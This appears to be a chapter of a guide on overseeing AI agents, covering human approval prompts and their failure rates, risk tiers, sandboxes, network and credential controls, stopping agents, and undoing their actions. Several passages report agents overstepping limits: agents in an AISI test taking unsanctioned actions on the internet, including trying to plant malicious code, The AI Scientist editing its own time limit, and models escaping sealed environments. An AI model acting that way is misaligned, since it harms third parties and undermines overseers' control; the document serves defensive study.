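No set of rules can settle every tool call, so an enforcement point may hold some calls until a person decides. The law firm's policy P-7 requires this for every attachment the document agent sends. Approval protects the firm only if the person examines the request and the software carries out their decision. Recent studies have found failures in both steps.

### The parts of an approval

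Suppose the document agent is ready to email its summary to the outside lawyer. The table lists the choices the firm has to make about the approval, with a weaker version of each.

| Part | For this email | A weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any outgoing attachment | Every tool call, however trivial |
| What the person sees | Recipient, file contents and earlier emails | "Allow this action?" |
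| What they approve | This file to this recipient, once | All use of the email tool |
| How long it holds | Until the agent sends the email, or 10:30 | Until someone remembers to cancel it |
| If nobody answers | The email stays unsent and a second reviewer gets the request | The agent waits indefinitely |

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is cautious, but it prevents users from leaving a large task to run unattended. Requiring approval for fewer kinds of action interrupts users less, though someone must decide in advance which ones need it.

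Approval requests often give people very little information about the action they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval mechanisms, finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

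AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing approvers a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. Including the agent's reasoning is questionable, because it might persuade the approver to allow a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, for this reason, the developers hide the agent's own messages from the model that checks its actions, and a tired employee is probably at least as easy to persuade as that model.

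An approval screen is more useful when it shows the agent's history alongside the current request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. With such a screen, a reviewer would be more likely to notice that twelve emails, each permitted on its own, together send out a client list.

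A person can approve one call, a whole plan or a standing permission. Standing permissions tend to be far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule for allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any Python script or something similar, which is nearly as permissive. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests an alternative in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, so a user could allow edits in one folder without allowing them everywhere.

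A standing permission needs an expiry date, because someone who clicked "don't ask again" in March may not remember it in June. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to treat even repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

AWS recommends a time limit on approval requests. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For an email, the safe default is not to send it. But if an agent asks to cancel a payment that is about to go out, doing nothing may be more harmful than cancelling it, so the firm has to set the default for each type of action.

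### Approver as one of five roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the task. The user is an approver at the fourth level and an observer at the fifth.

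The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task.

An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is effectively an observer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it was configured to have.

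Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Pilot participants found the five roles hard to interpret, so the survey instead used a scale from close supervision to independent work by the agent. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. How closely someone supervises an agent therefore seems to depend much more on the developer than on the activity. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

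### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that they accepted 93%, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. When the agent presents a plan, however, they reject it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a request that the reviewer should refuse.

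Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews an agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

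This is also the most direct evidence that approval weakens with repetition. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The testers were working on someone else's project and would lose nothing if a database were deleted, so developers protecting their own work might refuse more dangerous commands. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

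In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Data from real sessions also supports the experiment's finding, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

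A company can run a similar test on its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends measuring how often reviewers edit or reject requests and how long they take. Review time matters because a reviewer who approves forty payments in a minute is unlikely to have read them.

### What developers report about their own habits

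Wu and colleagues found little sign that people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, the share was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The 61% figure is easy to overstate because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, even if that type was low-risk. Across all respondents, 36% often approved internet access or the use of connected tools without close review, and 21% often did so for reading passwords or other sensitive files. The 21% figure is more worrying because reading a sensitive file leaves no trace in the finished code.

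Of respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how freely they approved actions. Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

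The survey can't show that approval weakens with repetition, which Wu and colleagues list only as a hypothesis for later work. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about it directly. Of the 107 who answered their questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents may well overstate their care. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

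Some of these people may be overseeing the agent by interrupting it instead of reviewing each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work well when an agent makes a mistake partway through a long task, but it is little use against something as fast as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

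*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups). The paper argues that the two problems are connected, because people who face a stream of prompts they can't interpret turn them off.

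### Whether the decision controls the action

A careful decision is worthless if the software ignores it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, applied two tests to find out whether approvals and rejections govern what happens. Refusal safety requires that no denied action takes effect after the decision, even if the agent later reverses it. Bounded authorisation completeness requires the agent to finish, within a set limit, every approved action that is still possible and still permitted. The work an agent still owes at any moment is:

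`P = A \ D`

A is the set of actions approved in the latest decision, D is the set of actions already completed, and P is the set of actions in A that are not in D.

An agent needs to pass a test that it takes no unapproved actions and a test that it carries out the approved ones. Both are necessary because an agent that refuses everything passes the first, and one that does everything passes the second. People tend to worry about unapproved actions, but a customer who approved the cancellation of two orders and later receives one of them also has reason to complain.

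The researchers looked for failures in three places: the model that chooses the tool calls, the harness that runs them, and the workflow that connects a decision to its effect. To test the models, they prepared 100 approval decisions in simulated retail tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They ran each one twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They checked the shop's records instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

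| What they tested | Approved work left undone | Rejected work carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 100 pairs each | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | Excluded from the sample | 4 of 59 |

The models never carried out a rejected action, but each was tested on 100 cases, so a true failure rate of up to 3.7% per model is still possible. In one of the seven unfinished cases, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the user had already approved. In another, it noticed a price difference and asked the user to confirm, which seems like good service. Deng and colleagues count both as unfinished but distinguish justified questions from lost work.

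CrewAI's failure was in the harness, which saved the approval when a task paused but, after certain kinds of pause, no longer had the approved step on its list of steps to run. All 672 runs completed once the scheduling was repaired. The runs were variations on 42 proposals, so the results show one fault that the researchers could reproduce reliably, not that CrewAI's users lose half their approved work.

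Google's Agent Development Kit lost work in another way. When a user approved two cancellations in one combined reply, only one went ahead, in all three tasks and with all three models. Both went ahead when the user approved them in separate replies.

A system can also act on an approval after its conditions are no longer met or the user has withdrawn it. In a banking test with the framework Agno, the user approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then left too little money to meet that condition, but the transfer still went through in all four test cases with each model. In other runs, the user cancelled one transfer and approved a different one, but the harness carried out the cancelled transfer before it processed the new instruction.

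The n8n workflows are perhaps the most troubling, because an approval step exists to enforce rejections. Three of the four faulty workflows never checked which button the person had pressed. After a rejection, they still sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth took the correct branch but then recorded the status as "Approved". None of this reached anyone, because the researchers intercepted the outside services. A reviewer who checked only that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four.

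Four in 59 is 6.8%, but Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and they warn that their results don't estimate how common such faults are. The sample also included only workflows in which approval worked, so it provides no evidence about lost approvals. A company can test its own workflows with little effort by pressing "Reject" in a test copy and checking what happens.

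### Sorting actions by risk

Reviewers can pay more attention to each request if they get fewer. AWS therefore divides actions into three tiers by their impact and whether anyone can undo them. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for security teams at financial firms.

| Risk | AWS | Fatouros and colleagues |
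|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent acts alone | The agent acts alone |
| Medium | The agent acts and tells the operator | An analyst countersigns first |
| High | A person approves first | A named person approves first and records a justification |

In the middle tier, AWS relies on someone reading the notification in time to reverse the action. That would suit changing a document, which the firm can restore, better than sending an email.

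The two schemes also differ in who assigns the tier. In the AWS scheme, the company writes the classification as policies, which a gateway enforces before the agent can act. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent decides how to route an action, using factors such as the action's severity, whether it is reversible and the agent's confidence. This is a weakness, because a malicious document could mislead the agent into classifying a dangerous action as routine, which would let it avoid the review meant to stop it. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested their proposed design.

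They present the tiers as a way to meet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight. Whether three tiers would be enough depends on what the approval can do. *Authorization Architectures* derives from the same article that a person must be able to withdraw approval mid-task and stop a call. An approval screen connected to one of the faulty n8n workflows would allow neither. A firm could also record a named approver for every serious action while its reviewers, like Anthropic's testers, missed most of the dangerous ones.

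### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were always in control because the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh quote this as a clear statement of the belief, which they reject, that putting a person in the loop amounts to oversight.

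A good reason to ask the user is that only they know what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history, and can say so if asked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

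Passi and Singh reply that the person approving an action often isn't in a position to judge it. They conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it and the ability to intervene in time. A pause button helps with control and timely intervention, but people still need to know when to press it. More reliable agents may be harder to oversee, because people stop expecting mistakes. Passi and Singh would keep approvals, but they want developers to choose deliberately where an agent should stop for inspection and to share responsibility for oversight with the organisations that use the agent.

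Others would replace most approvals with permissions set beforehand, but these can fail too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved or refused every action, some had a model decide the routine ones, and the rest wrote four standing rules in advance. They found that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants also set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision.

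The workloads were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Someone with 18 decisions to make can read each one, while the worst results in Anthropic's test came after more than 50 prompts. The two experiments suggest that individual approval is worth keeping for a small number of consequential actions, and that a company gains little by requiring it for everything else.

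A company can limit what an agent is able to do instead of asking a person to approve every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning its capacity to act. An agent that has only a calculator can run all day without supervision. A sandbox limits more useful agents in the same way and removes the need for many approval prompts, but the agent must not be able to change the limits. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, in which experiments ran over their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

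Whoever remains responsible for approvals also needs time to do the job. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. Requiring a named reviewer to sign every request makes that more likely if the reviewer has forty other requests waiting. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The researchers advise managers to count supervision as work and leave enough hours for it.

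## Containment: sandboxes, network limits and stopping an agent

Suppose hidden instructions in folder 18 lead the law firm's document agent to ask to run a script that copies client files to a stranger's server. The employee supervising the agent has forty requests waiting and approves this one too. If the agent runs in a sandbox that can contact only the mail gateway and the document store, the script will start but the copy will fail, even if nobody recognises the script as malicious.

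A sandbox applies the same limits to every program inside it, regardless of who wrote the program or why. But the sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing something the agent is allowed to reach.

### What a sandbox limits

The table shows how the firm might configure a sandbox for the document agent. The values are invented.

| Limit | Setting for the document agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
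| Files | Read folder 18; write only to a temporary folder | Reading other clients' files or editing the agent's own log |
| Network | Contact only the mail gateway and the document store | Sending files to any other address |
| Processes | At most 50 processes and 2 GB of memory | A faulty script slowing down other work on the same computer |
| Credentials | No passwords or keys inside the sandbox | Theft of a key, or use of one the agent happens to find |
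| Lifetime | Delete the sandbox at 10:30 | Leftover files or programs affecting a later task |

An agent may need wider limits at one point in a task than at another. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can tighten its rules while a program runs. A coding agent needs the internet to install a software package, but usually not to test it afterwards, so the sandbox can cut off the network when it detects the command that starts the tests. A hostile program could disguise its name, so the sandbox uses the command only as a signal to tighten the rules and relies on the operating system to enforce them.

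Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read private files without network access, while another contacts an outside service and receives only what the first stage passes to it. This makes it harder to extract private data using a malicious document, but such a document could still cause the first stage to include confidential text in what it passes on.

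Limiting how long a sandbox exists is useful even if the agent behaves well. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox reused across users can carry data or planted instructions from one user's session into another's. Teleport recommends setting an expiry time for the whole virtual machine, so that untrusted code exists only as long as the task needs it.

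### What the sandbox shares with its host

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how directly the agent's programs can reach the host's kernel.

With operating-system restrictions, the agent's programs run as ordinary processes, and the host's kernel blocks whatever the rules forbid. Containers give the processes their own view of the files and network but still use the host's kernel. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that handles the container's system calls, so fewer reach the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel.

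| Method | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions (Sandlock) | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | About 6 ms | No measurable slowdown in a database test |
| Container (Docker, without administrator rights) | The kernel | About 300 ms | Someone has to build and update an image of the software |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, through a program that handles most system calls | About 200 ms | Slower system calls and file access |
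| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms | A second kernel, and support for virtualisation on the host |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock and tested it against Docker on their own workstation. The gVisor and Firecracker figures may come from other machines, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Hosted services can take longer. Rivet's *Benchmarks* gives a median of 440 ms for E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, and 3,150 ms at the 99th percentile. Rivet, which sells a competing product, took these measurements in March 2026.

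Start-up time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. For a task with 200 commands, it would add about a minute with Docker and just over a second with Sandlock. An operator who keeps one sandbox for the whole session faces the delay only once, and can avoid most of it by starting a pool of sandboxes in advance.

Sandboxes can also start slowly because they have to load the packages and data that the agent's code needs. A single image containing everything is slow to load, while a small one lacks packages or data that many tasks need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepares a set of small snapshots, each suited to some of the code that agents write. The paper reports start-up times 3 to 22 times shorter than with existing methods using the same storage, and total running times 1.3 to 3.3 times shorter.

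A sandbox's overhead while the agent is running depends on the work. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports little overhead for programs that mostly calculate, and more for programs that make many system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20–40% slower. The paper describes this as acceptable because the model took 500–3,000 ms to respond.

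That reasoning is less convincing for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that tool calls and start-up took 55–60% of the total time, more than the model did. It also found that memory, more than processor time, limited how many agents could share a computer. Memory use peaked at up to 15.4 times its average. A limit near the average would therefore stop legitimate work, while a limit at the peak would leave most of the memory idle.

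Security is harder to measure than speed. A single flaw in the host's kernel can let an attacker escape a container. An attacker in a microVM would also have to break through the program that runs the virtual machine, which offers far less to attack. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud uses Firecracker microVMs to run customers' untrusted code. But it warns that how a microVM compares with the restrictions built into macOS depends on which attacks the operator expects, and it leaves that comparison to a separate study.

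Sandlock's speed also depends on assumptions. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel and leave attacks on it out of scope. Sandlock's memory limit counts the memory that programs request, which is adequate for a buggy script but weaker than the kernel's own limits against a program designed to exhaust memory. For an agent that runs code from strangers, a microVM seems worth an extra tenth of a second, particularly if the operator starts only one per session.

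### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

A strong sandbox with careless settings can still let an attacker out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that its security testers consider mandatory for coding agents:

- **Block network access except to known destinations.** An attacker who has misled the agent then can't easily send files out or take remote control of the computer.
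- **Block file writes outside the workspace.** A terminal's start-up file, for example, runs automatically whenever the user opens a new window. An agent that can edit it can get a command to run later, outside the sandbox.
- **Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can specify scripts that run at certain moments or commands that start a tool server, and both often run outside the sandbox.

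The third control applies inside the workspace too, and no approval should override it. A user who wants to change such a file has to edit it personally. NVIDIA is right to be strict here, because in Anthropic's study most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because coding agents write and run their own programs. A harness can inspect the command that starts a script but cannot control what the script does next. An attacker can also use an approved tool to call a forbidden one. Restrictions in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

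Many agents do not separate enforcement from the agent in this way. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source assistants they examined enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming messages. Anyone who gains control of that part may therefore also be able to bypass the rules.

For everything else, NVIDIA recommends rules in tiers. A company-wide list of forbidden files and destinations comes first, and users can't override it, even by approving an action. Next, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions then allow other actions the work requires, such as reading a particular key. The sandbox blocks everything else unless a person approves it, and each new attempt needs its own approval.

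NVIDIA recommends but doesn't require blocking reads outside the workspace. This seems too lenient for an agent that can contact any outside service. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a token it read from an unrelated file, and an agent can also send what it reads to a permitted destination.

### Egress control step by step

Egress control depends on there being no way round the component that enforces it. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source sandbox in which each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. If the document agent ran there, a connection to the firm's document store would work like this:

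1. A program in the sandbox requests a connection. The only route out is a private channel to a proxy on the host.
2. The proxy looks for the document store's name and port on a list of permitted destinations.
3. It finds the name on the list and looks up the numerical address itself. It refuses addresses on the internal network, and those of the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials.
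4. A separate service, which the agent can't reach, decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can redirect the name to another machine in between.
6. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy checks that the server name in the opening message matches the name the agent requested.

A destination that isn't on the list also needs a person's approval. The connection waits for up to two minutes, and the person must approve it on the host, where no program in the sandbox can imitate them. At most 16 requests can wait at once, which stops an agent from flooding the reviewer, but that is still a lot to read in two minutes.

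The steps follow this order because a sandbox that looked up addresses itself could send data out inside the names it looked up. The order also stops the proxy from looking a name up again after checking its address, since the second lookup could return a different, unchecked address.

A list of permitted destinations is still a coarse limit, because a permitted service may host pages belonging to many people, including an attacker. Wang and Zheng also support rules based on the type of request and the page, so that an agent could read from a code-hosting site but not publish there. A proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to apply these rules, and the programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate.

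### Using a service without holding its key

The document store accepts requests only with a valid key. Credential injection lets the agent use the key without ever receiving it. In Ghosh's design, it works as follows:

1. The operator gives the real key to the proxy on the host and specifies which service may receive it, and in which header (a labelled field at the start of a web request).
2. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a string that no service accepts as a key.
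3. The agent writes an ordinary request to the document store, with the placeholder where the key should be.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the service and the header match the operator's settings.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request over its own encrypted connection.
6. If the reply contains the key, the proxy removes it before passing the reply to the agent.
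7. The log records which key the proxy used and for which service, but not the key itself.

If a malicious document tells the agent to email its key to a stranger, the agent can send only the placeholder, which is useless to the stranger. On connections it decrypts, the proxy also blocks any placeholder that appears in the wrong place. It doesn't decrypt connections to services without an assigned key, so a placeholder could leave that way, but the real key could not.

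Credential injection protects the key from theft but does not reduce what the agent can do with it. If PocketOS had put its hosting token behind a proxy that injects credentials, the agent could still have sent the deletion request, and the proxy would have added a valid token to it. To block the request, the company would also have needed a narrower token or a rule against deletions.

Keys can also enter a sandbox in copied project files. Tracekit Box leaves out files that usually contain credentials when it copies a project, but a token pasted into an ordinary source file would still get in.

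Tracekit Box is an early version, and the evidence for it comes from its developer. It passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including one confirming that the proxy added a key for the right service and blocked it in the wrong header. Tests with malformed input revealed nine problems, all since fixed. These results show that the main features work, but do not establish that the software would stop a determined attacker. Tracekit Box also lacks Firecracker's extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine program on the host.

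### Harm through permitted channels

A proxy can more easily determine where a request is going than whether the agent should send it. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted service. A permitted service may also pass data on, for example if it fetches web pages on a user's behalf. The document agent's sandbox has to allow the mail gateway, so it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the confidential memo to the outside lawyer. Preventing that requires a policy check on the email itself.

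The incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained within an hour shows how much harm agents can still do from inside a working sandbox. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing the hacking abilities of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

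In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test.

No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The isolation protected the institute's own systems but not anyone else's, because the agents had an open internet connection.

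The figures aren't an estimate of how often agents behave this way. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and most of them were part of one sustained line of activity. Some agents reused accounts left by an earlier agent, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

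The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines soon after a security alert on 28 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions, and finer network controls like those it already used in its other evaluations. Staff will also have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

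Isolation has also failed. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model reached the open internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

### Stopping an agent

An operator who discovers an agent misbehaving can withdraw its credentials, cut its network connection, or freeze or delete its sandbox. The order matters because each step stops something different.

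Withdrawing credentials is the most urgent step if the agent is using an outside service. With credential injection, the operator can remove the key from the proxy, and the agent's next request will fail. If the key was inside the sandbox, the agent may have copied it elsewhere, so the operator has to cancel it at the service. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that can create other agents, deletes an agent's permissions when the operator retires that agent. It retires sub-agents first, starting with those furthest down the chain, so none keeps working after its parent is retired.

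Freezing suspends the processes in the sandbox but keeps their memory. Linux can do this with a signal that pauses a process until another signal resumes it. While the processes are suspended, the agent can't act, and investigators can examine what it was doing. Deleting the sandbox also stops the agent but may destroy evidence. In Tracekit Box, for example, files written outside the workspace exist only in memory and disappear with the virtual machine.

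It usually makes sense to cut off the agent's credentials and network access first, then freeze the sandbox, copy its memory and disk, and finally delete the sandbox. These steps don't stop work that the agent has already handed to another system. If the agent has asked a cloud service to delete a thousand files, the service will keep deleting them while the agent is frozen. The operator has to cancel that job at the service.

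### Restoring files and the agent's context

Once the agent has stopped, the operator may want to undo its changes. This is easiest for files inside the sandbox, because the host can save copies of them as the agent works. Sandlock can also hold back changes to files until the program finishes, then apply them, discard them or keep them for a person to review before they affect the original files.

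Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its own work. Before each new output from the model, the system saves a checkpoint with two parts:

`d_t = (c_t, s_t)`

Here c_t is the agent's context at step t, meaning the text the model receives, and s_t is the state of the files in its workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue.

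The researchers collected 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row. From the point where each run got stuck, they started two new attempts, one that could rewind and one that could only continue. The attempts that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks (15 of 50), compared with 8% (4 of 50) for the others.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files without changing them. Six of the files were deliberately damaged, and the agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which replaced those six with valid ones. An agent that continued after the mistake created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. One that restarted from the beginning each time recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent that could rewind returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs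 and finished the task.

Restoring only part of a checkpoint can be worse than restoring nothing. Across the full set of 82 tasks, the agent completed 62.2% without rewinding, 87.8% with rewinding, and 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files. In that last case, the agent continued as if the changes it made after the checkpoint had never happened, although they were still in the files. An operator who restores a sandbox by hand can expect the same problem if the agent's conversation and files no longer match.

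AgentRewind was designed to help agents finish their work, so its results don't show how well an operator could repair deliberate damage. The agent itself decided when to rewind, using test results to detect failures. An agent that emailed the wrong file but classed the task as successful would have nothing to prompt a rewind.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. *L3M* has the same limit. *Planarian* (2026) proposes snapshots that also cover the affected data in remote services, even if those services have no snapshot feature. This could restore a changed record in a remote database, but a colleague who had already read an email from the agent would still know what it said.

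### Effects that have left the system

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) divides the effects of an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The table applies these categories to the agents in the earlier examples.

| Effect | Example | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent overwrites a draft in its workspace | Restore the saved copy | Nothing, if nobody has used the new version |
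| Reversible with a backup | The agent deletes the wrong customer accounts | Restore the missing rows | Errors made while the rows were missing |
| Compensatable | The agent pays an invoice twice | Request a refund | Two payments and a refund in the accounts, and perhaps a fee |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a confidential memo to the other side's lawyer | Ask her to delete it | She may have read it |

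Even a reversible effect can be awkward to undo in a shared system. If the company restored its whole customer database to the previous night's snapshot, it would recover the deleted accounts but lose every order placed since. Copying back only the missing rows would keep those orders, but it requires a log that identifies the rows.

A compensating action, such as refunding a payment, counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. Someone has to define a suitable one for each operation beforehand, and the compensating action can also fail. The agent also has to know whether the original action took effect, which isn't always clear.

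Freezing an agent at the wrong moment could leave its operator unsure whether an action went through. A lost connection can create the same uncertainty. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription, and the payment service takes the money but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only a timeout error, so retrying might charge the customer twice, and giving up might leave the subscription unpaid.

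Sah and colleagues created this situation in 12 workflows on simulated services, including payments, messages and databases. They ran each task with and without the fault, and counted a recovery only if the agent achieved the right result without duplicating any action. The recovery rate covers only tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong:

`recovery rate = successes both with and without the fault ÷ successes without it = 1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 46.7%`

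Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs where the fault was absent, so their ability to do a task was a poor guide to their ability to recover from the fault. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in only about 21% and 22% of cases when they simply tried again. These rates are uncertain because they come from just 12 workflows, but they give no reason to expect that a better model alone will solve the problem.

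Changing the service helped much more. The agent can attach an identifier to each request, and a service that recognises a repeated identifier returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. Only three of the 12 workflows originally supported this. When the researchers added it to the other nine, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97.2%, with no duplicated actions.

The timing of the fault also mattered. The next table shows the commercial models' recovery rates on four of the workflows, each involving a change with several parts.

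| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with an identifier | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the result, then try again if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

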